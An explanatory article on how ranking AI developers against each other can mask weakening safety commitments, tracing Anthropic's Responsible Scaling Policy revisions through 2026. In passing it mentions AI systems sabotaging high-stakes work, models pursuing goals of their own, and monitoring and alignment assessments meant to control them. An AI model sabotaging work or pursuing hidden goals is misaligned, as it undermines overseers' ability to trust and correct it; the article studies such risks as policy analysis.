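# How judging frontier AI developers only against each other can hide falling safety standards

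## Why a ranking can stay the same while safety declines

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Public discussion of how safely they work often focuses on which company is the most or least careful and which has moved up since last year. Such comparisons use a relative standard, which judges a developer by what other developers do, whereas an absolute standard judges it against a fixed requirement. The same facts can lead to different judgments under the two standards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, ranked Anthropic first in its AI Safety Index with a C+ while reporting that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

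Many of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

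In a typical framework, the developer promises to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, controls deployment and monitors use in real time. Security here mainly means guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model independently. Other safeguards limit what ordinary users can get the model to do. Some developers also promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place, which is known as a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for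 halting development in eight.

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. Outsiders have little else to judge by. Bengio and colleagues point out that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

### What a rank records

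Suppose a grader gives every developer a safety score, where higher is safer. A developer's rank is then one plus the number of developers with a higher score. If s_i is the score of developer i,

rank of i = 1 + (number of developers j with s_j > s_i).

The scores enter this formula only through the question of who is above whom. Any change that preserves the order therefore leaves every rank alone, however large the change. Take three imaginary developers over two years, and a fixed minimum score of 60:

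| Developer | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Rank, year 1 | Rank, year 2 | Meets the minimum of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 1 | 1 | year 1 only |
| B | 50 | 40 | 2 | 2 | neither year |
| C | 30 | 25 | 3 | 3 | neither year |

All three developers have become less safe. The leader's score fell the most, by 15 points, but it still ranks first. The average score has dropped from 50 to 40, and none of them now meets the minimum.

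When B scores 50, developer A keeps sole first place with any score above 50. If B falls to 40, A only needs to stay above 40. A rival's decline therefore gives the leader more room to decline, and a company that looked only at its rank would have no reason to keep its score from falling below 55.

A developer's rank can also fall while its safety improves. If A had stayed at 70 while B rose from 50 to 55 and C rose from 30 to 60, B would have dropped to third place despite becoming safer. Without ties, one developer can move up only if another moves down, so ranks cannot show whether the group as a whole became more or less safe. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Those positions alone do not show how much of Meta's rise came from changes at Meta itself.

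Publishing the scores, or reporting who meets the minimum, would fix the problem in the table, but only because of the table's unstated assumption that 60 points' worth of safeguards is as adequate in year 2 as it was in year 1.

### When the requirement rises

Models can need stronger protections as they become more capable. For example, the leading developer might score 60, exactly what its current models require. Over the next year, it tests more thoroughly and tightens its security, raising its score to 65. But its models also become more capable, and operating them safely now requires 80. The developer ends the year 15 points short, although its practices improved.

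The developer would rank first, show progress over its own past, and still meet the old minimum of 60. The shortfall appears only when someone compares its safeguards with the dangers of the model now in use.

Safety frameworks already require stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An absolute standard therefore need not be a constant number. Let c be a model's capability, r(c) the level of safeguards that this capability requires, and s the level the developer has. The developer meets the standard if s is at least r(c). The rule r stays fixed, but the level it requires rises with c and does not depend on what competitors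 do.

Applying the test takes a good deal of judgement. The numbers in both examples are invented, and there is no agreed scale on which safeguards score 65 and the requirement stands at 80. Developers' frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative limits on risk, which Bengio and colleagues contrast with practice in aviation and nuclear power. Two competent people could accept the test's form and still disagree about whether a particular model passes. Rankings appeal partly because it is often easier to see that one company does more than another than to say how much is enough.

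### Shifting baselines and normalized deviance

Comparing a developer with its own past requires a baseline, and a baseline can shift without anyone noticing. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses from there. Because the stocks had already shrunk by then, each generation started from a lower baseline and missed the full decline. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), Monbiot, an environmental writer, gave the North Sea as an example. The baseline there is 1970, which makes today's stocks look almost natural, but by 1970 mechanised fishing had been under way for more than a century.

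A shifting baseline is a reference point that moves with the thing being measured, so that a decline goes unnoticed. There is fairly broad evidence that people's environmental baselines shift. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared older and younger people's perceptions of the environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. This tally ignores the size and statistical significance of the differences, and about 80 percent of all the measures gathered concerned fishers, farmers and others in primary industries.

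None of this is direct evidence about people who grade AI companies. Safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, and a grader can, in principle, look up what a company once promised, but the public record is incomplete. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and could not retrieve three versions known to have existed. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the replacements materially altered a commitment. Zhu argues that an auditor who works from the current text alone adopts every unannounced change as the new baseline, which can happen within one person's career.

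Pauly's idea is easily confused with the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The term describes how an organisation comes to accept its own departures from a rule. In January 1986, the rubber O-rings sealing a booster joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people. The shuttle's design did not allow for erosion of those rings. When erosion occurred on earlier flights, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the design could tolerate it, and NASA flew again.

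After that first acceptance, engineers took later damage as a sign that the design was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, traces this sequence for both the O-rings and the insulating foam that struck Columbia. Engineers judged each flight against the one before it, and added the damage to an experience base that the board likened to "an elastic waistband, expanding to hold larger deviations from the original design".

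Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but in the original records she found an organisation that followed its decision procedures consistently, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, her later chapter on both accidents, she writes that staff believed they had done everything possible for the mission's safety because they had followed all the rules. This makes the process hard to spot by looking for bad faith. Engineers also normally learn by revising their expectations after a safe flight, so from inside the organisation, the process can look identical to ordinary learning.

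Pauly's and Vaughan's cases differ in what an outsider could detect. Pauly's scientists broke no rule; they had never seen the sea when it held more fish. In Vaughan's case, NASA had a written specification all along, and anyone who compared the O-rings with it could have seen the departure. A frontier developer, however, writes the rule that it has to keep, so it can amend the rule so that the same practice no longer counts as a departure. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies write the standards against which others grade them.

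### How the baseline moves for an AI developer

A baseline for judging a frontier developer can move because the comparison group changes, the graders' expectations change, or the developer rewrites the promise others judge it by.

The comparison group changes whenever a company enters or leaves the field. In the earlier example, with scores of 70, 50 and 30, the middle developer is at the average. If a newcomer scores 10, the average falls to 40, and the middle developer is now well above it even though its own score hasn't changed. Something similar can happen inside a company's own risk assessment. Some developers define the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world where a rival's model is already available. If rivals release more dangerous models, that baseline becomes more dangerous, and the same new model appears to add less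 risk.

Graders' expectations can drift in either direction. A reviewer who has read a dozen weak system cards may start to see a mediocre one as good, which is Pauly's mechanism at the faster pace of the AI industry. Reviewers can also become stricter as they learn what to ask for. So neither a lower grade under stricter criteria nor a steady grade under looser criteria shows whether safety has declined. Scores from different years are comparable only if the grader kept the same criteria or re-graded the old material under the new ones.

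A developer can change a safety commitment by editing a few words. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Zhu found that the revised text instead makes the comparison with "historical rates". It also omits the factor of two. If AI itself speeds up research, "historical" could in time include years that were already fast, and a model would have to accelerate research more to reach the threshold. DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". In contrast, OpenAI's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's assistance to novices with the tools available in 2021.

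### Four things to measure

The examples above treat safety as a single score, but the evidence about real developers concerns four things: what a company has promised in writing, what it does in practice, what it discloses, and how much risk remains after its safeguards. One can improve while another gets worse.

Written commitments are the easiest to trace. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions, commitment by commitment, and found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or three quarters, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. But the revisions also introduced 173 new commitments, which together with the strengthened ones slightly outnumber the losses. Both totals are limited evidence, because they give the loss of a commitment to pause the same weight as the loss of a reporting detail. One human author coded the changes with help from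 language models, and no second person coded them independently. Looser commitments are also sometimes sensible corrections, and without change logs an outsider cannot tell adaptation from weakening, a point Zhu takes from an earlier assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Disclosure covers what a company lets others see, including what it says about its own revisions. For the eight pairs in which the developer published some account of the changes, Zhu judged that 64 percent of material changes could not be properly identified from that account, and that 30 percent were not mentioned even in general terms. Among weakened commitments, 70 percent could not be properly identified, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Readers who rely on developers' announcements will therefore tend to think the texts have weakened less than they have. Zhu draws no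 conclusion about motive; the people who write the announcements may simply be more enthusiastic about what they added.

A company's practices are harder to observe than its promises. A company can delete a promise without changing what it does, or keep the promise and ignore it. Bengio and colleagues expect adherence to vary between companies, and cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. The Midas Project reports a pattern in which companies seem to break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Because the Midas Project looks for violations, its list is better evidence that breaches occur than of how common they are.

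The other three are supposed to control residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, given how capable the model is. In the second worked example, residual risk rose while practice improved. Once safeguards are in place, frameworks commonly require the developer to analyse this risk or to make a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The estimate therefore usually comes from the company that wants to release the model, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, the developer's decision to accept the risk.

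## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and by July 2026 it had issued nine versions. Readers can use the texts and their changelogs to compare most promises with the ones they replaced. Anthropic also ranks first in the AI Safety Index, but its rank does not show that its promises have changed.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0: a wider exception and less frequent tests

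Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and grouped required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter sets. According to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), the company had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models they would cover. The policy included a pause commitment for both development and deployment.

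Anthropic could loosen these restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI itself would help in the defence. A rival that merely had weaker safeguards would not have met this condition.

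Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competition with a less careful company, although full safeguards remained the default. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

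The same version relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic had promised comprehensive tests every three months and now allowed six months between them. It explained in the changelog that the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also dropped its rules on using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) and on keeping a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold. It replaced them with general requirements, such as matching the effort a real adversary would make.

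Anthropic had not fully kept the old rules. On its policy page, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls from the first year:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had swapped some placeholder tasks without the policy update that one reading of the rules required.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

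Anthropic promised to track elicitation gaps more systematically. In the other three cases the remedy included a change to the policy itself.

Anthropic judged the risk from all four departures to be minimal, and a three-day delay is trivial. It also reported the departures itself and rewrote the rules in public, which distinguishes the episode from what Vaughan found at NASA. Still, a round of tests six months after the last one would be on time under version 2.0 but three months late under version 1.0. Someone who checks only Anthropic's compliance with its current policy would not see that the deadline had been loosened.

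Anthropic weakened two other promises in October 2024. Under version 1.0, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, it triggers further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3. Anthropic also stopped promising that ASL-2 security would protect against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's outputs.

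Other changes strengthened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. It replaced a list of tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also introduced written reports that gather the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the people who decide on its release.

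### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: two changes shortly before ASL-3

Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it said it would not maintain this commitment, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally group into levels and that the rule therefore added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This requires only a review, not a written set of tests by a deadline. Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later, roughly when the ASL-4 tests would have been due under the old commitment.

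Version 2.1 also made the list of dangers more detailed. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

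On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote in the ASL-3 security standard, which defines the attackers Anthropic must protect a model's weights from. Previously the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people within the company who act for a government or under pressure from one. The new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

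Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, more likely to cause that than theft of the weights, which few employees would be capable of. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 later the same month, so the stricter standard was narrower when the company first applied it than it had been at the start of May. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a mistake or weakened the standard to one it could meet unless they know whether its security already met the older wording.

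### Version 3.0: the end of the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the whole text of the previous policy. In the introduction, Anthropic states that the previous policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This describes an absolute standard, but version 2.0 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, but that readers could easily get the impression that it was binding itself.

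Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve alone what all of them need. The risk to society depends on every developer. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Its pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

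The conclusion depends on what a pause would cause. If rivals ignored it, society would lose a careful developer at the frontier and gain little. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company thinks the risks are serious, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem. Nobody had tested either prediction when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

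Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question either, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

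Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 omits that sentence. Williams and Freund read this as Anthropic no longer implying that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes on its own.

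### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 sorts safeguards into two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other lists measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Capability threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
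|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make novel weapons with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; share threat pathways and policy advice with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level SL4 |
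| Opportunities for an AI system to sabotage high-stakes work | Report capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Ambitious security research, AI-analysed logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better attack testing, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering users backed by top-tier states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

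Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting the industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, the threshold with the most demanding recommendations, it states an expectation about its position relative to other developers, writing that it will "broadly expect to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI".

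SL4 security, which would guard model weights against theft by states, is the clearest example of a commitment that version 3.0 changed to a recommendation. It was the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy.

Anthropic also changed the research threshold. Version 2.2 required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model crossed AI R&D-4, explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but warned that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped both AI R&D-4 and the promise of an affirmative case. It kept only a higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then begun to publish sabotage risk reports for its strongest models without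 waiting for them to cross the threshold, so part of the analysis continued after the requirement ended.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

An appendix to version 3.0 ties some safeguards to what competitors do. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, those at the research threshold.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A delay gives competitors time to catch up, so delaying can itself end the duty.

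"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

The last scenario, "General upleveling", concerns a single safeguard. If a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic need not delay anything in the meantime.

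Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, but only one of the rivals can show that its models are safe. The first duty to delay does not apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second does not apply either, because it requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless company is enough to rule it out. Anthropic might have to copy an inexpensive safeguard from the careful rival, but no clause requires it to delay, even though the pressure to cut corners would be greatest in a close race like this.

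Version 3.0 also changes what happens when Anthropic lacks information about its rivals. Under version 2.2, the full safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic had a reason to lower them. The duties to delay in version 3.0 require clear or strong evidence, so they tend to stay inactive when information is missing. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not know enough to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

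### What version 3.0 added and kept

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies one model, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence and its safeguards, estimate the absolute risk that remains, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must also record where its practice has departed from the previous report.

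The policy has a special rule for comparative arguments. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of other developers, what benefit it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, it needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors. In all cases, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small compared with that of its rivals. Version 3.0 therefore keeps an absolute standard for disclosure, but much of what Anthropic must do at the highest capability levels depends on other developers.

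The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and stresses that they are not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to grade itself openly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has missed it. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing the system's results with those of bounty programmes on Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

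Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that a reader could not assess its conclusions. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, then see a nearly complete text and publish their judgement. According to Anthropic, its models in February 2026 did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

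The ASL-3 protections also stayed in force. They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on trusted users' exemptions from those filters, and security for the model weights. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them whatever other developers do, so version 3.0 has at least one fixed minimum.

### How Williams and Freund judged the exchange

Williams and Freund's most useful observation is that Anthropic has reversed its default for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level and could come down if competitors did not adopt similar measures. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if others do, or if it has a clear lead. A reader who asks only whether Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals would find little difference, because both policies are conditional.

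Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. They argue that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Openly breaking a promise to pause by releasing a model would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but Anthropic will not face the same response if it concludes in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable and still defends the release. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

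They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They say the company could have promised more on its own too, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also object that the new documents still rely mostly on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

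They still ended up more positive, mainly because they compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, but then it would fall behind and, in the company's view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option because honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

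They also credit Anthropic with reporting on internal models, which can be dangerous even before release, and with explaining its decisions in a structured way that they found at no other frontier company. They value the Roadmap's concrete goals, the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere, and the willingness to keep revising a framework that will not stay adequate for long. They conclude that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

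The comparison of three courses is persuasive against keeping an empty promise, but it omits a fourth course, a narrower promise to pause that Anthropic could actually keep, such as one tied to a particular safeguard. Their own proposals for additional unilateral commitments point in that direction. Their reassurance that Anthropic "is not lowering any of its existing mitigations" is right about the change from version 2.2 to 3.0, but it uses version 2.2 as the baseline, and that version had already narrowed the ASL-3 security standard nine months earlier.

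### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: smaller revisions in both directions

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, makes clear that Anthropic may pause development or deployment even when no scenario in Appendix A requires it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the wording that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to improve its models' safety in other cases too. Anthropic described this wording as a clarification. It does not restore the old commitment, because Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and still decide against one.

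Version 3.2, dated 29 April, strengthened outside control. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose its external reviewers after consulting the board and the Trust. Under version 3.2, the Trust must approve the choice, can request reviews that the policy does not otherwise require, and must receive regular briefings.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit. It lowers the required harm to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but it probably requires a more capable model, since a model can help a team significantly without replacing its top expert. A footnote suggests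 comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that stays fixed as newer models spread.

The research threshold was harder to define, and Anthropic revised it in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4, of 8 July. It now counts as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, in a trend likely to lead to further acceleration.

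"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means a roughly 81-fold gain in a single year. The threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, even if progress would be far slower without the tools.

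Version 3.0 measured this against the fixed years 2018–2024. Version 3.4 uses both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. This avoids the drift that Zhu's comparison showed in Google DeepMind's "historical rates" by excluding years in which AI sped up the research from the baseline. But someone has to decide which years to exclude, and if Anthropic attributes a fast year to causes other than AI, that year can raise the baseline.

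Other changes in version 3.4 affect disclosure, some increasing it and others reducing it. Anthropic must now say so each time it removes something from a public Risk Report. Version 3.0 promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for this change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the policy changes since the previous report, including both redefined thresholds, which makes it harder for new wording to become the baseline unnoticed.

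Version 3.4 was still the latest in November 2026, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

### The research threshold in November 2026

That month Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from an investor filing dated 10 November. Anthropic based it on forecasts for future models and on the overall pace of its progress, not on the observed abilities of its current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called that assessment uncertain.

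Others thought the models might have crossed the threshold earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private version of the August report, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, a METR colleague who did not work on the project, concluded from the public material that they already had.

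Readers cannot determine for themselves whether the threshold was crossed. METR disclosed in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But METR, an outside organisation, had seen that evidence and could say publicly that the threshold might have been crossed, which no earlier version of the policy had guaranteed.

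Under version 3.4, the declaration activates Anthropic's plans for automated research, including the security projects, logs and alignment assessments. The stricter recommendations remain non-binding. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, Appendix A could also require it to delay, depending on how its rivals are doing.

The episode lends some support to one argument for version 3.0. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. With lighter consequences, Anthropic declared this threshold met based on a forecast. But this is a single case, and Anthropic made the declaration in a prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

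Later in November, Anthropic went beyond what it had written by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a delay in training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators stationed inside the company. It had promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give them access comparable to that of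 its own risk teams.

Anthropic's practice therefore became more cautious nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Anyone who judged the company by its written commitments alone would have missed this. But a voluntary pause gives outsiders less to rely on, because version 3.4 has no rule on when a pause should begin or what Anthropic must achieve before it ends.

The table compares earlier wordings with version 3.4, and lists new obligations as tightened.

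| Direction | Commitment | Earlier wording | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened | Pausing | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk acceptable (to v2.2) | Delay required only in two competitor scenarios; otherwise at Anthropic's discretion |
| Loosened | Exception for competitors' conduct | Extreme emergency only (v1.0); a rival without equivalent safeguards (v2.0) | Lower starting level; stronger safeguards if rivals have them or Anthropic leads |
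| Loosened | Security against theft by states | ASL-4 standard, a company commitment (v2.2) | Industry recommendation |
| Loosened | Insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard | Only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders (v2.1) | All sophisticated and all state-compromised insiders, since v2.2 |
| Loosened | Tests for the next safety level | Ready by the time models reach the current level (before v2.1) | No such duty |
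| Loosened | Affirmative case on misalignment | Required at AI R&D-4 (v2.2) | A "strong argument", as an industry recommendation at a higher threshold |
| Loosened | Staff access to complete Risk Reports | All regular-clearance staff (v3.0) | At least 200 employees |
| Tightened | Account of overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards (v2.0) | Risk Report every three to six months, including absolute risk and some internal models |
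| Tightened | Published safety goals | Non-binding descriptions of planned safeguards (2024) | Required Roadmap with public grading, though the goals do not bind |
| Tightened | External review | Outside expert input on assessments (v2.0) | Published review in defined cases or, publicly or privately, at the Trust's request; the Trust approves reviewers |
| Tightened | Matching a competitor's better safeguard | No such duty (v2.2) | Significant effort if the cost is similar |
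| Unchanged | ASL-3 protections in use | In force since May 2025 | Maintain or improve, whatever rivals do |
| Unchanged | Officer responsible for the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer (v1.0) | Same post |

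## Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

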